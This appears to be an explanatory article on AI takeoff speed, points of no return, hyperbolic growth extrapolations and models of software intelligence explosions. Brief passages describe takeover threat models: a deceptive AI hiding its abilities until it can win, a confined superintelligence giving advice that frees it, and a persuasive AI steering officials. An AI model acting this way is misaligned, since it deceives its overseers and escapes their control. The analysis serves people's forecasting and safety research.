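# AI takeoff timelines and whether the shift to AI decision-making could become unstoppable by about 2040

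## What a takeoff and a point of no return are

An AI takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI can do nearly all mental work as well as a skilled person, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A point of no return is the date after which people can no longer significantly change how that transition goes. Both ideas are part of the claim that AI will pass human level, improve faster and faster, and take over so much of the world's decision-making that by about 2040 nobody will be able to stop the shift.

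The claim has five parts: AI reaches human level, it then accelerates its own development, people and organisations transfer more and more decisions to it, governments and other institutions respond too slowly to steer the process, and the change becomes irreversible. Each part can be true or false separately. Human-level AI could arrive and research could still move slowly, for lack of chips or of time to run experiments. AI could advance quickly inside a few companies while courts, hospitals and ministries kept making decisions much as before. Slow institutions do little harm if the change is also slow. A society could also hand over most of its decisions but keep the means to take them back.

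If each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. This calculation covers only one route to irreversibility. The shift could also become irreversible in fewer steps, with AI well below human level. The 2040 claim depends on timing too, because a chain completed in 2070 would not make it true.

### Origins

Alan Turing thought in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas. The usual account of how this might happen comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.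 Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much further progress each improvement makes possible, which Good left open. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

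Good's paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took a darker view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He quoted Good's passage, including its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used "singularity" to mean the moment when greater-than-human intelligence appears and existing models of the future stop working. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used the same word for an event he dated to 2045.) Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons did far more computing than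 most researchers supposed, the machines of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s without anything ever "waking up".

Vinge's window closes in four years, and AI can now do some of the hardest mental work. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed several independent checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the million-dollar Millennium problems would be solved by the end of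 the year. AI has helped solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. In software, TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* describes a demonstration in which more than a thousand agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 built a working prototype operating system in eight days. It is still unclear how far this ability carries over to everyday work. According to Understanding AI, models that can solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

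### Measures of takeoff speed

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a teaching text from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after advanced AI arrives, from timelines, which concern when it arrives. Most of the literature uses the terms the same way, but there is less agreement on how to measure takeoff speed.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories are easy to grasp but leave the start and finish vague. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, complained in a note for the research group AI Impacts that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

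In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a measurable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore have about four years of growth at more than six times today's rate before output began doubling in a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to build than the invention itself. He therefore expected somebody to build slightly worse AI first, and thought that this AI would already transform the economy.

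The historical data mostly support Christiano, though they are limited. Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for periods when output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found only two, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for those millennia are very thin.

In a comment on the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano worked through a simple case in which total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total has already roughly doubled, and a little ordinary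 human growth completes the doubling. Because this four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts, the takeoff is just barely slow by Christiano's definition. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and the economy has grown by only about an eighth in the previous four years. That counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI improved smoothly throughout.

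In a real economy, unlike in this sum, people and AI working together may produce more than the two would separately, and Christiano expected that to slow takeoff considerably. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it in scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a sudden takeoff, rejects economic output as a measure. He mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI kills everyone, so the statistics would never show a period of spectacular growth. The blogger Scott Alexander gives three reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Regulators may keep useful but imperfect AI off the market for years. A deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it could win. And progress that is smooth on one scale can be a jump on another.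 Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Only the third reason is a problem for the idea behind Christiano's definition. The other two explain why output might be a bad measure of progress even if that progress is gradual.

Alexander points out that if the change is gradual, people will see it coming and can test weaker systems and win governments' support, though no single actor will be in control. If it is sudden, people have to finish the safety work beforehand, and whoever has the first system decides nearly everything.

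Even a gradual takeoff may leave little time. Alexander later compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope has no sudden breaks but is still dangerous. He was writing on Astral Codex Ten about researcher Tom Davidson's model of what many people had been calling slow takeoff. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. AI would be clever enough to do the jobs before it actually automated them, because companies would need to adapt the systems and physical work would require robots. Davidson's timeline is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and it is shorter than one or two legislative terms. People who expect a slow takeoff should also expect powerful AI sooner than those who expect a sudden one, because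 early AI would already have been speeding up the work. On a graph of ability against time, the gradual curve is therefore higher at every point.

By early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, thought that takeoff speed had become the main hidden disagreement between people who worry about AI and people who don't. Many in both camps now expect something they call human-level AI within a few years. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of science by mid-2028, and asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would then happen in one calendar year. On the fast view, AI first spends some months improving its own software, with little visible effect outside, and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI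 must also automate the physical side of its own production, including chips and factories, which takes years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or just not to stagnate. They can therefore expect human-level AI next year without expecting any takeoff.

### The point of no return

All these measures track what AI can do or what it produces. In the 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, defined as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. The argument began with career planning. A plan that takes fifteen years to work is useless if the outcome is settled in ten, even if AI doesn't take over until year twenty.

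The post describes three ways this could happen. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and competitors are about to build their own, with no time to dissuade them. In the second, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. Only the laboratory case needs anything like human-level AI. Kokotajlo adds that influence may decline over several years and that the decline may already have begun, an idea close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment.

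The definition's weakness is that it concerns the influence of "AI risk reducers", a small group that can lose an argument the rest of society could reopen. In the persuasion case, a parliament could still pass a law, but nobody can convince it to. Kokotajlo's conclusion uses a broader meaning, the date when it is too late to change the direction of events, and a claim about humanity in 2040 needs that broader meaning.

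In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo considers whether anyone would notice the point of no return passing. AI ability would cause both faster economic growth and loss of control, but the two may require different abilities and follow after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them together. Speeding up the whole economy takes AI that is cheaper than human workers, along with new products, new factories and years of competition against established firms. Steering a political faction might take just one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. That system would only need to persuade officials that the existing safeguards work, which many respected people would be saying anyway. In that case the point of no return would come years before any visible change.

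The point of no return can also come years after dramatic change, as Kokotajlo grants. Cheap, limited AI might remake the economy while people still made the important decisions, and minor disasters might teach them caution. The change would then be a warning that people still had time to act on.

Kokotajlo offered a historical precedent for a point of no return that comes before economic growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. World output took off only around 1850. A commenter replied that Britain's population grew from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, or 0.39% a year, about twice the world rate and very fast by the standards of earlier centuries. An observer watching the leading countries would have seen that something unusual was happening.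 Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought. It still suggests that world averages are a poor place to look for early signs of such a shift.

### Three meanings of "unstoppable"

People who call the shift to AI unstoppable may mean that halting it is technically impossible, that halting it would require giving up too much, or that nobody with the power to halt it will.

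Technical impossibility means that no available action would work, even if every government agreed to try. Vinge argued that this would be true of superintelligence. A confined mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. The argument depends on that enormous advantage in speed, and it does not apply to AI systems that still need people to run their data centres and supply electricity, since those people can turn them off.

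The shift to AI decision-making could become unstoppable in practice if society depends too heavily on AI systems to switch them off. Suppose the off switch works, but AI systems run payments, the power grid and hospital schedules, and the people who once did this work have retired without training replacements. Switching the systems off would still be possible, but as disruptive as giving up electricity. This dependence grows gradually, and a society can limit it by paying for backup staff and procedures that it hopes never to use.

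The shift could also be politically impossible to stop, even if no machine rebels and society does not depend on AI. Vinge thought that progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. Kokotajlo's scenario of profitable narrow AI is another example. But the claim that nobody will act is a prediction about people, and a bad accident, an election or a treaty could prove it wrong. Vinge also left room for human influence, comparing humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and can at least choose where to nudge.

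These conditions can be met many years apart. A race between governments might make a halt politically hopeless in 2027, even though it would still be technically simple in 2035. If relations between the two governments improved in 2030, a halt would become politically possible again, but better relations would not help if a superintelligence had already escaped control.

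## Extrapolating long-run growth to a date

The oldest method of dating a singularity fits a curve to the acceleration in a long record of human population or economic output, then extends the curve until it reaches infinity. It uses no information about AI. The best-known fits give dates from 2026 to 2078, and the earliest date, in November 2026, has passed.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

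A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same. At 3% a year an economy doubles about every 23 years, whether it is small or large, and it is finite at every future date. In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with size, so each doubling is quicker than the one before. One equation covers both cases:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the size of the population or economy, t is time, and a is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of a·x^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is simply a, and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as x rises. Moving the x terms to one side and integrating from a starting size x₀ gives

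x^(−b) = x₀^(−b) − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a·b·x₀^b). The left-hand side, 1/x^b, can reach zero only if x becomes infinite. So x reaches infinity at that date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Any b above zero, however small, produces one.

The term a·x₀^b is the growth rate at the start, so the time left equals 1 divided by the product of b and that rate. An economy growing at 4% a year has 25 years left if b is 1, and 50 years left if b is 0.5. Modest errors in b or the growth rate can therefore move the date by decades.

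Suppose a quantity grows as 1/(2047 − t), the case where b is 1. It equals 1/40 in 2007, then doubles to 1/20 in 2027, 1/10 in 2037 and 1/5 in 2042. Each doubling takes half the time left until 2047, so these three take 20, 10 and 5 years, and infinitely many more fit before 2047. The growth rate is 2.5% a year in 2007, which would seem unremarkable, then 10% in 2037 and 100% in 2046.

### The fits and their dates

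Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published the first famous fit in *Science* in 1960. They used 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and found a b very close to 1 and a singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. Their title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, a joke because that day was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. They reasoned that animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may cope better with nature than a small one. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

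Kremer (1993) gave an economic explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Many people can use the same idea at once, so a population twice as large should have twice as many inventors and improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumed, following Malthus, that any gain in output leads to more people, so technology determines the size of the population. Together these make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the equation above with b equal to 1. In Kremer's estimates for one million BC to 1990, each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more annual growth. Kremer gave no date for infinite population, but if the 1990 population of 5.3 billion had grown at the fitted rate, the time-left formula would give about 2026, very close to von Foerster's date.

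Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extended the exercise to world output and to stock indices, including a Dow Jones series going back to 1790. Their simplest fits put the singularity at 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index. They then added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, and got 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. Extra terms always improve a fit, and they acknowledged that the data fixed the date only loosely, since curves with the population singularity set at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the recent acceleration. They interpreted the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and thought the transition might already have begun.

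The most careful of these projections is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman of the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Roodman used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, over which it rose from about $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on $400 each) to $73.6 trillion. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. Roodman built random shocks into the growth process itself, so a plague or an early invention affects all later growth. In one simulated history the economy explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not by AD 5000.

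Starting from 2019, the fitted model gave a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that no explosion ever comes. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible, not almost certain. These odds allow for random events and for uncertainty about the model's constants, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong, which is a much larger risk. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates b at 0.55.

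Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a different kind of calculation. His law of accelerating returns states that technologies such as computer chips improve exponentially, and that their success attracts more investment, which raises the exponential rate. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. Such growth outpaces any ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get a date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he projected that by 2045 a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. A lower threshold would give an earlier date. The forecaster Theodore Modis objected that real growth processes usually follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens.

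### Why the population curve failed

The 1960 curve predicted population well for about thirty years. It gave roughly 5 billion people for 1990, slightly below the actual number. In UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, the historian Alan MacEachern notes that the curve beat most demographers' forecasts during the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to lag behind it only around 1993. The gap then grew quickly, and for 2023 the curve gives around 50 billion people, compared with an actual population of 8.06 billion.

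The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman. By 1980 the formula implied a growth rate of 2.1% and rising, but actual growth averaged 1.8% over the next decade. The population stayed above the curve for some years more only because rapid growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put it ahead.

Kremer attributed the slowdown to rising income. Raising children takes time, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children. Population growth can therefore slow without famine or overcrowding. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted governments to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and it is now slightly below half, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

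The world had about 8.3 billion people in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. According to *Global population to peak this century*, from the sustainability institute IISD, the global fertility rate has fallen from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3, and the UN projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The peak may come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that global fertility probably fell below replacement level in 2026 for the first time in history, according to Kurs' *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. The population can still grow for decades after that because so many people are young.

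Curve-fitting has not been much better at predicting when growth will end. Yakovenko replaced the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The world's population seems to have passed that number already, four years before the predicted peak and while still growing, although the World Bank data he used run slightly lower than the UN's.

### Weak data and the choice of curve

Ancient population figures are estimates, not counts. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates most of these fits use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For still earlier dates, researchers relied on the ecologist Edward Deevey, who, as Hanson (2000) complained, cited no sources for his figures. Early output figures are even less reliable. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating World GDP*, estimated income before 1820 partly by assuming it had a fixed relationship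 with population growth. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's series, so the agreement they found between population and output is less impressive than it looks, because for most of the period the output series is largely built from the population series.

Kremer had a reasonable reply to doubts about ancient population data. Ancient growth rates were so close to zero that even a large proportional error hardly changes them, and three other sets of estimates showed the same relationship between population and growth. He also used a test that doesn't need ancient population figures. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500, and they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03.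 Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and fire-making, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The probability of the rankings by technology and land area matching by chance is 1 in 120. However, five regions are too few to establish an equation, and Kremer's own calibration gave the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. The test supports the link between people and ideas but does little to help extrapolate growth to a date.

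The date also depends on which centuries are included in the fit. Yakovenko found that population followed one accelerating curve until about 1700 and a much steeper one from 1700 to 2000. The later curve reaches infinity in 2030, and the earlier one in 3130. Someone who fitted the earlier data in 1700 would therefore have predicted a date 1,100 years later than the current one, which suggests that von Foerster overstated how accurately the date could have been predicted in Charlemagne's time.

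Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then forecasting the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90% of the simulated paths, so the Industrial Revolution was a larger break than the model allows. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulated paths. With b at 0.55, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. In Roodman's price-adjusted figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or about 3.7% a year. Putting that rate into the time-left formula moves the date to the late 2060s. Output in 2019 was still close to the curve, but its growth rate was well below the curve's. Population had gone through the same stage in the 1980s.

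The economist Robin Hanson describes world output as a succession of three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady doubling time, rather than as a single accelerating curve (*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, 1998). On this view, the fit of a smooth hyperbola would be an accident of when the modes changed. The view doesn't imply a finite-time singularity, but it allows growth to speed up sharply. In a message announcing the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson suggested that the economy might enter a faster mode within about 50 years, doubling somewhere between every month and every four years. That forecast rests on only two earlier transitions. The data don't settle whether growth followed one curve or a series of modes. Kremer found no statistical break at 1800 in the full population record, but could find one after dropping the observations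 after 1960.

Nobody in this literature expects an infinite economy. New inventions take time to spread, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that any fixed delay in the feedback prevents the singularity in a family of such growth models. Even then, growth in those models outpaces any exponential. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, output shot upward and then collapsed. He concluded that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could either surge or collapse.

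### Restarting the loop with AI

For most of history, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this feedback loop to explain both the acceleration of growth over 10,000 years and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150. In this account, growth accelerated as long as extra output led to a larger population, and the acceleration ended when richer families began having fewer children.

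AI could close the loop again, because if AI systems can do the work of researchers, a society can turn output into chips and electricity, and so into more researchers, without anyone having more children. Roodman illustrates how strong such a loop can be with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting four times as much in the next round adds four units to each input, taking them from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first round.

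Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results are very sensitive to the returns to the inputs. If returns are slightly too low, growth fades, and if they are slightly higher, output rises rapidly to infinity. This is true, and it amounts to saying that the outcome depends on whether b is above or below zero. But steady growth also needs a special assumption. Roodman points out that the standard models produce it by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. Population growth is the more natural basis for steady growth, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same pace.

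If AI does restart the loop, the historical fits can't predict the new date, because their b describes a process in which each new researcher took about twenty years to raise and educate. A company can start another copy of an AI model as soon as it has the chips to run it. The date would depend on when AI can replace researchers and on a new value of b for research done by machines, which economists now estimate from the history of software.

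## How automated AI research could speed itself up

AI companies improve their models by using more and better chips and by getting more out of the chips they already have. The second is called software progress, and it includes better algorithms, better training data, more efficient ways to run a finished model, and better tools for the model to use. If AI did all the research behind software progress, each improvement would also improve the researchers, which would restore the old feedback loop between output and researchers within a single company.

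AI researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI helping to build better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on an explosion driven by software, which needs no new chips. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

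### The loop step by step

Suppose a model can do everything a good AI researcher does at a computer, and a company runs many copies of it. If the copies find a way to run the model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which can all look for the next improvement. The copies might instead find a better training method, which would make the next model a better researcher. In both cases the company gets more research done without hiring anyone or adding chips.

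Software improvements can complete the feedback loop faster than hardware improvements because developers can use an improved model almost immediately, while a better chip requires factories and data centres that take years to build. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares how long one cycle of the loop takes for different kinds of improvement. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that connects it to tools, in seconds, but improving the scaffold without changing the model probably soon stops helping.

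Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but a faster computer sped up only part of their work, and people did the rest at their usual pace. As AI takes over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work needed for the next one.

The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people the leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power for running models could produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the daily total by this average gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if we allow for a tenfold error either way.

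This calculation assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and that none of OpenAI's computing power would go to its customers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that the first such models might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the extra thinking time to matter less soon afterwards, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling quickly.

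A large workforce makes progress faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

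If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two copies finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the previous one.

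### The feedback equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be the quality of AI software, E the amount of research labour, and g the growth rate of A. Then

g = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is below 1, some of the added researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

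While people do the research, E depends on hiring. After full automation, it depends on A. If A measures how cheaply a company can run its models, doubling A lets it run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The equation becomes

g = c·A^(λ−β)

with a new constant c. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, with λ − β in the place of b. The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. In Eth and Davidson's example r is about 0.6 when progress slows down and 1.7 when it explodes.

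The equation also shows how long an acceleration takes. Each 1% rise in A raises g by λ − β per cent, and A itself grows at the rate g, so

dg/dt = (λ−β)·g²

It follows that 1/g falls at the constant rate λ − β. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start,

1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ−β)·t

Progress is ten times as fast when 1/g has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, which happens at

t = 0.9/((λ−β)·g₀)

Suppose that λ is 1 and that software initially improves threefold a year, which makes g₀ about 1.1. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 4.9 years if r is 1.2 (which makes β 0.83), after 1.7 years if r is 1.9, and after 17 years if r is 1.05. An r above 1 therefore does not guarantee a fast explosion.

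Chan and colleagues estimate that software progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39, and they assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, and they count the first nine, which take 17 months in total. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

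Two of these values make the date early. The first is the doubling time of 4.5 months, which means more than sixfold growth a year, compared with threefold in the example above. The second is the λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, although researchers are usually expected to get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the formula gives 21 months at Chan and colleagues' growth rate, and almost three years if software improves threefold a year.

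Their calculation is also conservative in that it starts from today's pace. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers, progress should speed up immediately. Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time would fall from about six months to one or two. If it starts at one month, λ is 1 and r is only 1.2, a further tenfold acceleration takes about eight months.

The jump also means progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still become about 30 times better in slightly under a year before progress became much slower.

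### Estimates of r

The value of r for AI research has to be estimated from data, and the data are poor. The basic method is to compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field, and results by existing estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the resources needed to reach a given level of performance. They had only one average rate of improvement for each field, so they combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions to get a range of plausible values.

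Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models the estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and for reinforcement learning the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval is entirely above 1.

Counting language papers misses much of the research behind language models. For example, the models depend heavily on residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight because it makes up roughly that share of research spending. With that weighting, total inputs grew slightly faster than software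 improved, which puts r at about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, and including it would raise r.

These estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, while a software-driven explosion would have to happen without that growth. Ho and Whitfill found that, under one standard assumption about how computing power and researchers combine, holding computing power fixed would divide all their estimates by three, putting every one below 1.

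Other errors could mean the true r is lower or higher than estimated. Chan and colleagues note that some software improvements work well only in very large training runs, so growth in computing power may account for some of what looks like software progress. That would make the true r lower. But most estimates cover only pretraining, leaving out later training and better tools, which would make it higher. Eth and Davidson first estimated that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips.

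The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether r is above or below 1. The difference matters far more in the long run than at first. With λ at 1, an r of 0.96 would slow progress by about 13% over the first five doublings of software quality, and an r of 1.2 would speed it up by 78%. Someone who saw only those doublings could easily mistake one case for the other. The individual exponents are even less certain than their ratio. The 17-month calculation relies on a λ above 1, which Ho and Whitfill regard as unrealistic, though they also think the data are too limited to estimate λ well.

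### Capability and efficiency

Measuring software quality with a single number implies that a better researcher is equivalent to more researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely hold a conversation, would arguably change little. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly objects that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

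Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress then depends on how fast people do theirs. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

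This gives each channel its own r, and both have to be above 1. To measure efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the fall in computing power that models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, combined with three estimates from training. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research staff at 0.86, so r for efficiency is 1.07.

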